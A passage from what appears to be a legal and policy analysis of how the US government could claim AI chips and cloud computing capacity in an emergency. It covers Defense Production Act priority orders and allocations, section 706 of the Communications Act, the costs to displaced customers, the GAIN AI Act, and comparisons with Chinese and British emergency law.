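Micron would have to accept a rated order placed in the United States. The rating would have no force at its plants in Taiwan and Japan, but Micron runs those plants and can tell them what to make first, as far as local law allows. Nvidia has no such control over TSMC and would have to negotiate. Large customers can often pay a chipmaker to speed up an urgent batch, which delays another customer's. The Pentagon can ask South Korean firms for help under its supply arrangement with South Korea's government, but it has no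 such arrangement with Taiwan.

These limits matter mainly if the government wants more chips made. Nvidia decides who gets the chips that come back from Taiwan, and American law governs that decision, so the Pentagon can take another customer's place in line without TSMC's help.

### What Taiwan and South Korea could claim

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act lets the economics ministry suspend exports during a war, a threat to national security or a serious shortage. A separate mobilisation law prepares the state to requisition goods and facilities once the president declares an emergency. Taiwan has used similar powers in peacetime. In January 2020 it banned mask exports and began requisitioning the output of its mask factories, more than a month before France did the same.

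South Korea's Price Stabilization Act lets the government direct producers and sellers for up to five months, including how much they make and ship. Officials used it for masks in 2020, and in 2021 for the urea solution that diesel lorries need, after China restricted exports. The country's wartime laws also allow requisition.

Neither government has an obvious use for 20,000 AI chips, so either would be more likely to stop exports, to protect its own industry or to gain leverage in a dispute. Nvidia would then be legally required to put the Pentagon first but would have no chips to deliver. China did much the same to Nexperia's customers in 2025, when it blocked exports of finished chips at the packaging stage.

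### Who waits

In a hypothetical example, a designer ships 100,000 chips a month and has orders for all of them: 50,000 from a large cloud company, 30,000 from an AI developer, and 20,000 from a group of universities and hospitals. A rated order then arrives for 20,000 chips by the end of the month. The designer must fill it, but the regulation lets it choose which unrated customers wait.

| Chips this month | Ordered | Designer spreads the delay | Designer protects its largest customers |
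|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Cloud company | 50,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| AI developer | 30,000 | 24,000 | 30,000 |
| Universities and hospitals | 20,000 | 16,000 | 0 |
| Total | 120,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The designer has a commercial reason to protect its largest customers, since the cloud company will probably spend far more next year than the universities. Officials could prevent it from doing so only with an allocation.

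Suppose the universities wait and the designer has also sold out every later month. Delivering their chips in the second month would push 20,000 other chips into the third, and so on, so some customer would always be a month late. The backlog shrinks only when output exceeds what the designer has already sold. With 5,000 spare chips a month from the second month, it would clear in the fifth.

A standing order causes longer delays. If the government takes 20,000 chips every month for a year and output stays flat, unrated customers end the year 240,000 chips behind. The designer can send them only 80,000 a month, so that backlog would add three months to a new customer's wait.

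The government also needs a building with enough power to run the chips. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, 20,000 chips need 30 megawatts, about as much as a small town. If the building isn't ready, chips that a university was using will sit in boxes, much as some shipyards in 1942 held steel they could not use for 18 months.

### Why the order may add no chips

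Suppose each AI chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory and memory makers can supply 800,000 stacks a month. That is enough for only 100,000 chips, even if TSMC can make 130,000 processors a month and package 110,000. If a rated order persuaded TSMC to make 150,000 processors a month, 50,000 of them would have no memory.

To ship 20,000 more chips, the designer needs another 160,000 memory stacks, at eight per chip. If those stacks come from a rival designer whose chips also use eight, the rival ships 20,000 fewer chips and the total doesn't change. Diverting packaging capacity from a rival has the same effect. If packaging were the limit instead of memory, more memory wouldn't increase output.

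A priority order would increase the total supply of AI chips only if the part in short supply were diverted from a less urgent use. Memory makers could produce more high-bandwidth memory by converting lines that make ordinary memory for phones and laptops. Micron has said that high-bandwidth memory needs about three times as many wafers as standard memory for the same number of bits, so phone and laptop makers would lose about three gigabytes for each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory gained. Conversion also takes months, and most of the lines are in South Korea, where the US government could request conversion but not require it.

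### What the displaced customer can claim

Suppose the universities agreed to pay $30,000 a chip and the market price has since risen to $40,000. They had planned to rent out the chips at $2 an hour. If all 20,000 chips would have run for 730 hours a month, a month's delay costs the universities up to $29 million in lost rent.

The universities would probably recover nothing, because section 707 protects the designer and the rule in the Omnia steel case protects the government. They are still better off than Omnia, which lost its purchase altogether, because they get the chips at their low price, though late. If a standing order led the designer to cancel the sale, they would lose a discount worth $200 million and still have no claim.

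Once the universities own the chips, however, the designer can't divert them, and the government would have to pay just compensation if it took them under another law. A buyer worried about rated orders might therefore want ownership to pass when the chips leave the packaging plant rather than when they arrive.

The wording of the order could also make a $200 million difference to the universities. If officials told the designer to transfer the universities' contract to the government at $30,000 a chip, the universities could rely on the Brooks-Scanlon ship case to claim the contract's value. An ordinary rated order at the usual price avoids the risk of such a claim.

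### A government cloud

Joel Dodge, who later criticised the threat against Anthropic, had earlier proposed using the Defense Production Act to buy AI chips. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argued that a president could start a government-owned cloud even if Congress did not fund one directly. He wanted it to weaken the hold of a few large companies over the computing that researchers and new firms need. The plan has five steps:

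1. The President declares that AI chips are essential to national defence, that industry will not otherwise supply enough, and that Title III is the cheapest, quickest and most practical remedy.
2. Alternatively, he waives those findings by determining that a shortage would severely impair national defence. The waiver also removes the rule that Congress must approve Title III purchases above $50 million.
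3. An agency buys the chips with money from the Defense Production Act Fund.
4. If suppliers have sold out, the agency uses Title I to put its order first.
5. An executive order tells an agency to run the cloud, perhaps by expanding a pilot programme in which the National Science Foundation gives researchers access to private companies' clouds.

The priority in step 4 would be easier to obtain than Dodge suggests, because he mistakenly treats the findings on scarcity and hardship as a condition of every Title I order. The agency would still need an approved programme. The National Science Foundation cannot rate its own orders, so another agency would have to help it.

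The purchase itself is harder to fit into the law. The Congressional Research Service notes that Title III money can go only to "domestic sources", which are businesses in the United States or Canada and sometimes in Britain or Australia. The Act's definition also covers where a firm does the work and buys its components. Nvidia is a domestic business, but its chips come mainly from Taiwan and their memory mainly from South Korea. Title III is also meant to build up American industrial capacity, and buying Taiwanese-made chips does little to achieve that. Chips made in Arizona would fit better, but packaging would still be a problem.

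Dodge's aim of weakening the large cloud companies would also help anyone who challenged the plan. A rated order diverts chips that those companies would otherwise receive. If the government then used the chips to compete for the same customers, a court might doubt that national defence was the real purpose. A cloud for military and scientific work would be easier to defend than the service for the general public that Dodge hoped it would become.

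Dodge accepts that buying scarce chips could displace other important users. He cites GAO interviews from 2022 in which an expert warned that defence orders might come at the expense of a maker of lifesaving medical equipment. He expected the pressure to ease as new factories opened.

### How many chips the money would buy

Congress gave the Defense Production Act Fund $588 million in fiscal 2024. Dodge gives $30,000 as the upper price of the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. At that price, the money would have bought 19,600 chips, with nothing left for other purchases. He compares this with an estimate that Microsoft needed 20,000 servers of eight chips each, or 160,000 chips, to add ChatGPT to its Bing search engine.

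Dodge also points to a $750 million limit on the fund. The limit applies to unspent money carried over at the end of a year, not counting money appropriated that year. It stops an agency from saving up for a large purchase, but it would not stop Congress from providing $5 billion to spend at once.

Prices have since risen, though newer chips do several times as much work. Nvidia publishes no price list. Jensen Huang said in 2024 that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The company now sells a newer generation, Vera Rubin. A buyer also needs servers, networking, a building and electricity.

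The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026), lists $321.9 million for Defense Production Act purchases in fiscal 2026, plus $1 billion from the 2025 budget law. The White House budget office has moved $910 million of the $1 billion to the Energy Department for energy projects, leaving about $412 million for everything else the fund supports. At an assumed $50,000 a chip, the full $412 million would buy about 8,200 chips, or two and a half days of the illustrative designer's output.

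For fiscal 2027 the Defense Department has asked for about $30.4 billion in Defense Production Act funding. The main items the Congressional Research Service lists are chemicals, critical minerals and munitions. The House bill to renew the Act would let the fund carry over $2 billion and drop the need for Congress to approve large purchases. But it would abolish the waiver Dodge relies on and limit priority orders to declared emergencies. The government could then buy chips more easily, but would have more trouble getting them ahead of other customers.

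The Pentagon has adopted the idea of government-owned computing without relying on Dodge's fund. FedScoop reports that the department has requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputers and data centres in fiscal 2027, under the name AI Arsenal. If half the money went on chips at $50,000 each, it would buy 295,000, which would take nearly 15 months to deliver under an order for 20,000 a month.

Congress has not provided that money. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the administration wanted $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure from a $350 billion package that could pass the Senate by a simple majority. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reported in December 2026 that the package appeared to be at a dead end. Without the money, priority over other buyers is of little use, because the government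 still has to pay for each chip.

Dodge suggests that officials could buy more with the fund by threatening to use chip patents without permission, as Tommy Thompson did with Cipro in 2001. This would probably work badly for chips. Bayer faced a real loss because Apotex could already make the antibiotic, but a rival chip designer could not copy Nvidia's processor quickly even with the patents. It would also need the detailed design files, the software and manufacturing capacity at TSMC.

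### Taking chips that are already running

A government that needs chips quickly might want ones that are already installed, because it wouldn't have to wait for memory, packaging or electricity. But the Defense Production Act no longer allows requisition, and the surviving seizure laws apply mainly to firms that don't fill an order for something they make. Those laws probably don't cover chips owned by a company that rents out computing, since it doesn't make them.

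If the President designated AI chips as scarce, the Act's ban on hoarding might cover some uninstalled chips. It would not cover chips in use, and a fast-growing cloud company could justify a large stock by saying the chips were for a data centre opening next quarter.

Removing installed chips would waste much of their value. Engineers wire thousands of them into a cluster that works as one machine, often with liquid cooling. If officials took 20,000 chips from a cluster of 100,000, they would have to dismantle, move and rebuild their share, and the owner would have to rearrange the rest. The owner could claim the market value of the chips and, if the taking were temporary, perhaps the value of customers it lost, as the Kimball laundry did. It would usually make more sense for officials to use the chips where they are, which is a claim on cloud capacity.

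### Giving American buyers first call

Some members of Congress have tried to put all American buyers, not just the government, ahead of certain foreign ones. The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, would have changed export law rather than the Defense Production Act. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before getting a licence to sell them to China or another "country of concern".

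According to ExecutiveGov, the chipmaker would have had to announce the planned sale for at least 15 business days and favour any American buyer able to complete the purchase within 15 days. According to Mondaq, it would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders and did not expect the export to create one.

Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* stresses that this is not an export ban, since companies could still sell chips that Americans did not want. In a shortage, however, it would work almost like one. If the designer in the example wanted to send 10,000 chips to China while American customers were waiting for 20,000, it could not truthfully make the certification and would get no licence. The American customers would then get the 10,000 chips at the normal price, without the government buying anything. The law would not rank these customers,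 so the cloud company could still get the chips before the universities.

Supporters base their argument on the fixed supply of chips. Gregory Allen, an analyst Transformer interviewed, argues that each chip sold abroad means one fewer for another customer. The memory example supports his argument as long as the shortage lasts.

Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* points out that foreign buyers would negotiate knowing that an American could take the deal at the last minute, which would make American chips worth less abroad. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, objects that the rule would cover even older AI chips. That objection is fair for chips Americans no longer want, although the chipmaker could then sell them abroad after the notice period.

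The GAIN AI Act is not law. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it from the final version. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia led the lobbying against it with White House support. On 3 December 2026 Huang told senators that the most advanced chips should go to American companies, and Banks reminded him of Nvidia's lobbying against the Act.

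Banks now supports the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congressional leaders have agreed to put it in this year's defence bill, which has not yet passed. The act would block those sales but would not give American buyers a right to the chips.

The Commerce Department had already adopted a milder domestic-first rule. In January 2026 it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, an older chip, to China, with limits tied to sales to American customers, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). By November Nvidia had stopped those sales and was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Eastland reports that it still earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October. A rule like the GAIN AI Act would therefore free few advanced chips today, unless Congress extended it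 to buyers in friendly countries.

### Capacity and orders abroad

A rated order does little direct harm to the incentive to build factories, because the government pays the usual price. The designer might even gain from a multi-year government contract, because memory makers and TSMC want evidence of lasting demand before they spend tens of billions of dollars on a plant. Large purchases encouraged American mask makers to buy machines in 2020 for the same reason.

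The harm is more likely to come from how displaced customers respond. A cloud company that expects to lose a fifth of its chips might order a fifth more than it needs, or place the same order with two designers. Manufacturers did this with copper in 1942. TSMC then couldn't tell how much of the demand was real, and might build too much capacity, or too little for fear of overbuilding. Officials could reduce the problem by announcing the size and end date of a rated programme.

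Foreign customers also have reason to worry that a designer under pressure in Washington may delay a French or Japanese order before an American one. Section 707 might not protect the designer in a foreign court. These customers can't easily switch suppliers now, because the other leading AI chip designers are mostly American and equally subject to rated orders, while Chinese designers have their own shortages. Over several years, foreign customers could pay for alternatives, as Nexperia and its Chinese arm each began to do after their split. One order for 20,000 chips probably wouldn't lead them to do that, but frequent orders might.

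The law could also discourage chipmakers from building in the United States, since a rated order binds TSMC in Arizona but not in Taiwan. The effect is probably small, because TSMC would receive its normal price for the rated wafers, and subsidies, tariffs, construction costs and its American customers' wishes matter much more to where it builds. Its main loss would be the goodwill of a customer such as Apple, whose wafers were delayed.

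## How a government could claim cloud capacity

A government that needs computing within days could claim time on AI chips that are already running instead of waiting for new ones. The provider would keep the chips, the building and the staff, and run the government's programs in place of another customer's. The natural unit for such a claim is the chip-hour, which is one chip working for one hour. Ten thousand chips for 30 days come to 7.2 million chip-hours.

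American law probably already gives the government priority over other cloud customers. It is much less clear that any current law would let it take over a data centre.

### What a provider can free, and how fast

Providers sell the same machines on different terms, and the terms largely determine how quickly a machine becomes available.

| Kind of capacity | What the customer has bought | How the provider can free it |
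|---|---|---|
| Interruptible | Cheap time that the provider may withdraw | Within minutes; Amazon gives two minutes' warning |
| On demand | Time by the hour, with no fixed end | Over hours or days by refusing new rentals, or in minutes by cutting customers off |
| Reserved | A set number of machines for a fixed period | By breaking the reservation, unless the machines are idle |
| The provider's own use | Nothing, because the provider runs its own products on them | As soon as its managers agree |

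Interruptible chips are the easiest to free, but they may not suit the agency because they are often scattered in small groups across several sites. That is fine for running thousands of separate simulations or answering many users' questions. Training a large model, however, requires thousands of chips in one fast network, because the chips exchange results after each step and all of them wait for the slowest. An agency that wants to train a large model would therefore probably need a block of chips that someone else has reserved.

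The customer in that block may be training a model too. Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state from which the run can restart. If the model consists of a trillion numbers and the checkpoint needs 12 bytes for each, a link carrying 100 gigabits a second would copy the 12-terabyte checkpoint in 16 minutes. A petabyte of training data would take about 22 hours.

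Moving the data therefore takes a day. Finding another available cluster of the same size is harder, and in a shortage there may be none. In that case, the run stops for 30 days or continues more slowly on fewer chips after engineers divide the work again.

### Does Title I cover rented computing?

The priority power almost certainly covers cloud rentals, since agencies already give priority ratings to orders for IT services. In 2024, the Commerce Department also made its regulation fit services better by replacing "items" in several places with "industrial resources", a term that includes services (Federal Register, 2024).

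The allocation power covers services and facilities, and the Act defines both broadly. In the U.S. Code, services include any effort needed for "other national defense programs and activities". Renting out machines in a data centre fits both definitions. The Energy Department had to stretch "facilities" to order a mostly empty pipeline into use in California, but a full data centre is an easier case because it has a limited supply to divide among competing customers. The main uncertainty is that officials have little experience with the power. Rozenshtein cites James Baker's finding that governments have barely used it since the Korean War.

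In August 2026 the White House removed data centres and cloud services from its list of critical and emerging technologies, according to CNews' *Белый дом вычеркнул ЦОДы из списка критически важных технологий США* (2026). Agencies consult that list when they set export controls, screen foreign investment and award funding. CNews links the change to a policy of spending federal money where it complements private investment, since companies were already building data centres on a record scale. The list is not part of the Defense Production Act, so the removal does not take cloud services out of Title I. A provider could still use it as evidence against a claim that the government had long considered cloud services critical.

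The priorities regulation has an exclusion for communications services that probably covers the fibre line into a data centre but not the chips inside. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials may not apply the regulation to "communications services subject to Executive Order 13618", a 2012 order about keeping officials in contact during emergencies. Although the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Architecture* describes cloud computing as "an internet-based service model", a chip that is training a model is not carrying anybody's message. An agency with a rated order for chips might need separate priority, under the communications rules, for the line that carries its data.

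The provider's right to insist on its regular terms of sale could cause more trouble. According to the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), companies that want large-scale computing must often sign long-term contracts. Suppose a provider rents blocks of 10,000 chips only by the year, at $2 per chip-hour. It could hold the agency to a $175 million contract even if the agency needs the chips for only one month. The Commerce Department could direct the provider to accept a shorter term, but the agency couldn't do so itself.

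Paperwork can also delay access to cloud capacity. A provider might clear interruptible chips in two minutes, but it has 15 working days to answer an ordinary rated order. Only an order for emergency preparedness can shorten that deadline to hours.

If the Defense Production Act lapses on 11 December 2026, Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, the fallback for AI chips, will not help much with cloud capacity. It covers articles and materials for the armed forces, and computing time is neither. The Pentagon could try to keep placing rated orders under its existing contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

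### Section 706 and the data centre

The Communications Act of 1934 contains separate emergency powers, in section 706, which have no expiry date. The U.S. Code gives the President three that might seem to apply to a data centre:

- **Priority for messages.** During a war in which the United States is engaged, the President can give essential communications priority "with any carrier".
- **Control of radio equipment.** In a war, a threat of war or another national emergency, the President can close or take over radio stations and certain devices that emit radio waves.
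- **Control of wire facilities.** In a war or a threat of war, the President can close "any facility or station for wire communication", or let a government department use or control it.

The reach of the priority power depends on the meaning of "carrier". JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) takes it to mean mobile and landline phone companies. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *How terminological ambiguities in Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934*, Matthew Conaty, a former chief of an enforcement division at the Federal Communications Commission, worries that under a wider meaning a president could use the power to slow hostile platforms or the data centres that run them. He notes that the commission has repeatedly tried to classify internet access providers as carriers. A federal appeals court rejected its latest attempt in January 2025. Even a broad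 reading would not give an agency any chips, because the power only changes whose messages travel first.

The radio power has the lowest threshold, since any national emergency is enough to invoke it. Every server gives off faint radio waves, but the section covers only devices that could serve as a navigational aid from more than five miles away, which a rack of AI chips could not.

The government's best argument relies on its power over wire facilities. The Communications Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services "incidental to" sending signals by cable, and a data centre contains many cables and routers. The provider would reply that its customers pay for computing and that the transmission is incidental to the computing. A court would probably accept the provider's argument for AI chips, but perhaps not for routers.

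Conaty expects judges to defer to a president who claims that national security requires an action, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Century-Old Law Could Result in Concerning Executive Control Over Mass Communications*. He relies partly on a 1919 case in which the Supreme Court declined to examine the President's reasons for taking over the telephone system. That case is weaker support for a claim on AI chips, because nobody disputed that a telephone company ran telephone lines, while it is unclear whether Congress authorised the President to treat a data centre as a wire facility. In the steel seizure case, the Court decided a question about what Congress had authorised against the President, even though American troops were fighting at the time.

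Section 706 requires payment for use or control. The President sets the amount and sends it to Congress, which has to appropriate the money. An owner who disagrees with the amount receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest. Under a wartime order by Roosevelt, the head of the agency that used the facility worked out the payment, subject to the President's approval. Customers receive no compensation. The *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a bill described by Rep. Anna Eshoo's office, would have required the government to compensate both customers and the provider after a shutdown, but it did not become law.

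### China and Britain

Chinese law covers data centres much more directly. The National Defence Mobilisation Law, as passed in 2010, lets the state requisition "civil resources" after it has ordered a mobilisation and found its own reserves insufficient. The term includes equipment, premises and facilities that organisations own or use, so it could cover both owned and rented servers. Everyone has a duty to comply. The state must return what it took, restore anything it altered and compensate for direct economic losses under state rules. A separate article lets the state place information networks under control.

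The mobilisation law may matter less in practice than ownership. Some of China's largest cloud providers belong to state-owned telephone companies, and the state can ask them to free up capacity without declaring a mobilisation. A private provider such as Alibaba has more to lose than an American company by refusing an informal request, and is less likely to find support in court.

In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers a general power to make emergency regulations, which can allow the requisition of property with or without compensation. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing law must be inadequate. Regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. They must also respect the European Convention on Human Rights,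 which would make it hard to defend taking a data centre without compensation. No government used these powers in the Act's first two decades, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Britain's power therefore covers more than the American one but is more limited in time. Ministers could take over a server hall, which the Defense Production Act no longer allows, but they would need Parliament's approval within a week.

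### Ten thousand chips for 30 days

Suppose an American agency needs 10,000 chips for 30 days from a provider that has 100,000, all in use. Customers have reserved 70,000 at $2 per chip-hour, rent 20,000 on demand at $3, and use 10,000 as interruptible capacity at $1. The prices are invented, but the gaps between them are realistic. The agency pays the on-demand price, $21.6 million in total.

| Method | Whose chips the agency uses | Other income the provider loses | Provider's net gain |
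|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order, scattered chips | 10,000 interruptible | $7.2 million | $14.4 million |
| Priority order, one connected block | 10,000 reserved | $14.4 million | $7.2 million |
| Allocation, a tenth from each group | 7,000 reserved, 2,000 on demand, 1,000 interruptible | $15.1 million | $6.5 million |
| Temporary requisition of one hall | 10,000 reserved | $14.4 million | $7.2 million, if a court sets the rent at $3 |

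If a priority order is for scattered chips, the provider fills it by withdrawing interruptible machines, as those customers' contracts already allow. The customers lose cheap computing but have no legal claim, and would have none even without the Defense Production Act. The provider earns more than twice as much from the chips as it did before.

The connected block is different because a customer with a reservation has to leave it. The provider might offer that customer the interruptible chips instead, which works if its jobs can run on scattered machines. Otherwise the customer has to rent elsewhere. At $3 per chip-hour, that would cost it $7.2 million more than its reservation, the same amount the provider gains. If the shortage has raised the price to $4, the extra cost is $14.4 million.

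Section 707 should protect the provider from claims for the cost of a late product or a missed scientific deadline, but it probably doesn't let the provider keep money for hours it never delivered. A customer that paid in advance should therefore get a refund for those hours.

The agency's price could also be disputed, because it depends on which unrated order is comparable. A month-long block of 10,000 chips resembles a reservation more than an hourly rental. At the reserved price, the agency would pay $14.4 million, and the provider would neither gain nor lose by displacing a reserved customer.

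An allocation lets officials decide who gives up the chips. They could spread the cut evenly, as in the table, or spare hospitals and take more from advertisers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a firm must generally accept an allocation order and can't charge more because of it. If officials ordered the provider to hold 10,000 chips ready for a week before the agency placed its order, the provider would lose about $3.5 million under the even cut. The agency would owe nothing for the idle time unless a contract required payment.

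It is unclear whether any US law authorizes a temporary requisition. Section 706 would authorize one only during a war or threat of war, and only if a court treated the hall as a wire facility. If the taking were lawful, the provider could claim a market rent. It might also claim compensation for customers who never returned, as the Kimball laundry did, but its case would be weaker because it could still serve them with its remaining 90,000 chips.

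A customer with reserved capacity would be in Omnia's position, because the government would have frustrated its contract but not taken it. If the government used servers that a customer owned, even in a data centre where that customer rented space and power, it would be taking the customer's property and would have to pay for it. Companies that fear a requisition therefore have some reason to own their hardware, even if they could rent identical machines.

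### What would get in the way

A priority order reaches foreign customers more easily than foreign data centres. A German carmaker renting chips in Virginia can lose its place to an American agency, although the order has no legal force over the same provider's machines in Frankfurt. The provider could voluntarily move the carmaker's work to Frankfurt if it had room there. If it cut the carmaker off instead, a German court might not accept section 707 as a defence. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, foreign governments were already worried about depending on American cloud providers. Displacing even one customer this way would give them a reason to pay for alternatives.

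A rated order gives the agency time on a machine but no right to read the data the previous customer stored there. The provider has to let customers copy their data and then wipe the machines before admitting the agency. With a requisition, the government might control the building before this was done, so officials would need rules on who could access the disks.

Classified work narrows the choice further because the government normally allows secret data only in accredited facilities, on separate networks and with cleared staff. Large cloud providers run some such sites, but accreditation takes far longer than 30 days, so an agency can't convert an ordinary data hall during a crisis. Commercial chips claimed at short notice would therefore mostly suit unclassified work, such as modelling an epidemic or checking public software for flaws.

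The government would also need the provider's engineers to replace failed chips, manage the network and fix software, and the priority power can't make them stay. This is one reason a priority order, under which the provider runs the service as usual, would work better than a seizure. The agency may also need licences from software companies, and the provider can pass the order's priority rating on to suppliers only for what it needs to fill the order.

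Several large providers, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, develop AI models and also rent chips to their competitors. Suppose the provider's own AI team uses 20,000 of the 70,000 reserved chips and a rival developer uses 15,000. If the provider must free up 10,000 chips and may choose whose work waits, it has a commercial incentive to interrupt the rival.

The exemption for things a firm makes only for its own use reinforces this bias. A company that trains models in a data centre it has never rented out could keep working, while a start-up that rents its chips could lose them. An allocation could correct the imbalance because it covers facilities as well as contracts, so officials could take the same share of capacity from the provider's own team as from its customers. But officials would have to know how the provider uses its machines, and the provider would have an incentive to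 describe its own work as urgent.

### Contracted reserves and public machines

Many of these problems are easier to settle before an emergency. The AI Action Plan proposed agreements with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure that would give the Pentagon a formal right to priority computing access in a national emergency (Defense One, 2025). Defense One describes the plan as granting this access, but a policy goal does not bind a provider until the provider signs an agreement.

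Such an agreement would resemble the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, with chips in place of aircraft. It could name the sites, fix the price, set the notice period and require the provider to keep some machines in accredited data halls. It could also protect particular users, since an agency claiming chips quickly might otherwise displace a contractor that runs another agency's system. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls "continuity of compute" a national security priority because federal agencies increasingly depend on AI systems.

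The cost of an emergency reserve of chips depends on what the provider would otherwise have done with them. Suppose it would have rented out 10,000 chips on reservation at $2 per chip-hour, but must now rent them as interruptible capacity at $1 so that it can clear them when the agency calls. It loses $1 per chip-hour, or $87.6 million a year, and will want at least that as a fee. Buying 10,000 chips at $50,000 each would cost $500 million, or $100 million a year over five years, not counting a building or electricity. The reserve is somewhat cheaper, but the agency gets the chips only in an emergency.

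If the provider already rents out 10,000 interruptible chips, the fee could be much lower, because the agreement would only stop it from reserving those chips for someone else. The agency would still have to pay extra for chips in one connected block, so a contracted reserve is cheap mainly for scattered computing that the provider already treats as interruptible.

The Action Plan also called for a financial market in computing, with spot and forward contracts like those for commodities. In a mature market, an agency could buy the right to use 10,000 chips next month, as an airline buys fuel in advance, and it could pay holders of reservations to give them up. This would identify the customers who least mind giving up capacity, which neither a priority order nor an allocation does. But in a severe shortage, the price might be very high.

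Governments also own computers, which they can reassign without using compulsory powers. The US Energy Department runs some of the world's largest supercomputers at its national laboratories, including El Capitan in California, which has more than 40,000 accelerator chips and serves the nuclear weapons programme. The European Union's 2021 regulation on shared supercomputers lets the Union request direct access for emergencies and for its security. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public machine in Bristol, has about 5,400 chips, so even if every researcher stopped using it, it could meet only roughly half the agency's need in the example.

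The US National Science Foundation's research pilot is less useful as a reserve because it mostly arranges access to other organisations' computers. The Action Plan calls for more help from technology companies to expand it. In an emergency, the pilot's users would compete with the agency for the same scarce chips.

In March 2020 the White House, the Energy Department and IBM announced a voluntary consortium that gave Covid-19 researchers time on government, university and commercial machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft took part. The arrangement worked without rated orders, but demand for computing was much lower than it is now. A provider that can rent out every chip it owns gives up more revenue by volunteering. Airlines would likewise have given up more in the Gulf War if demand for travel had been strong.

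### Claiming computing is different from stopping it

In November 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the government should have power to block risky training. That would be a safety regulation. The regulator would have to show that the model is dangerous, whereas an agency claiming chips has to show that it needs them. Blocking a training run would also leave the machines available for others to rent.

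Payment also differs, because the government buys the chip-hours it claims, whereas a regulator does not normally compensate a company whose dangerous activity it forbids. If a regulator blocked a run, the developer would lose the value of the run, but the provider might lose nothing if another customer took the chips.

A priority order would be a poor substitute for a block that Congress had not authorised. To interrupt a training run on 20,000 chips for 30 days at $3 per chip-hour, the government would have to buy $43.2 million of computing it did not need and give a false reason for the order. The developer could restart from its last checkpoint on another provider's machines. Section 706 also includes a power to close wire facilities, but applying it to data centres raises the same difficulty as applying the power to use them, and closing a whole site would stop every other customer's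 work. An effective block would have to apply to the developer at every provider, so regulators would need to know who is training what. The government collected that information under Biden's 2023 order until Trump revoked it.
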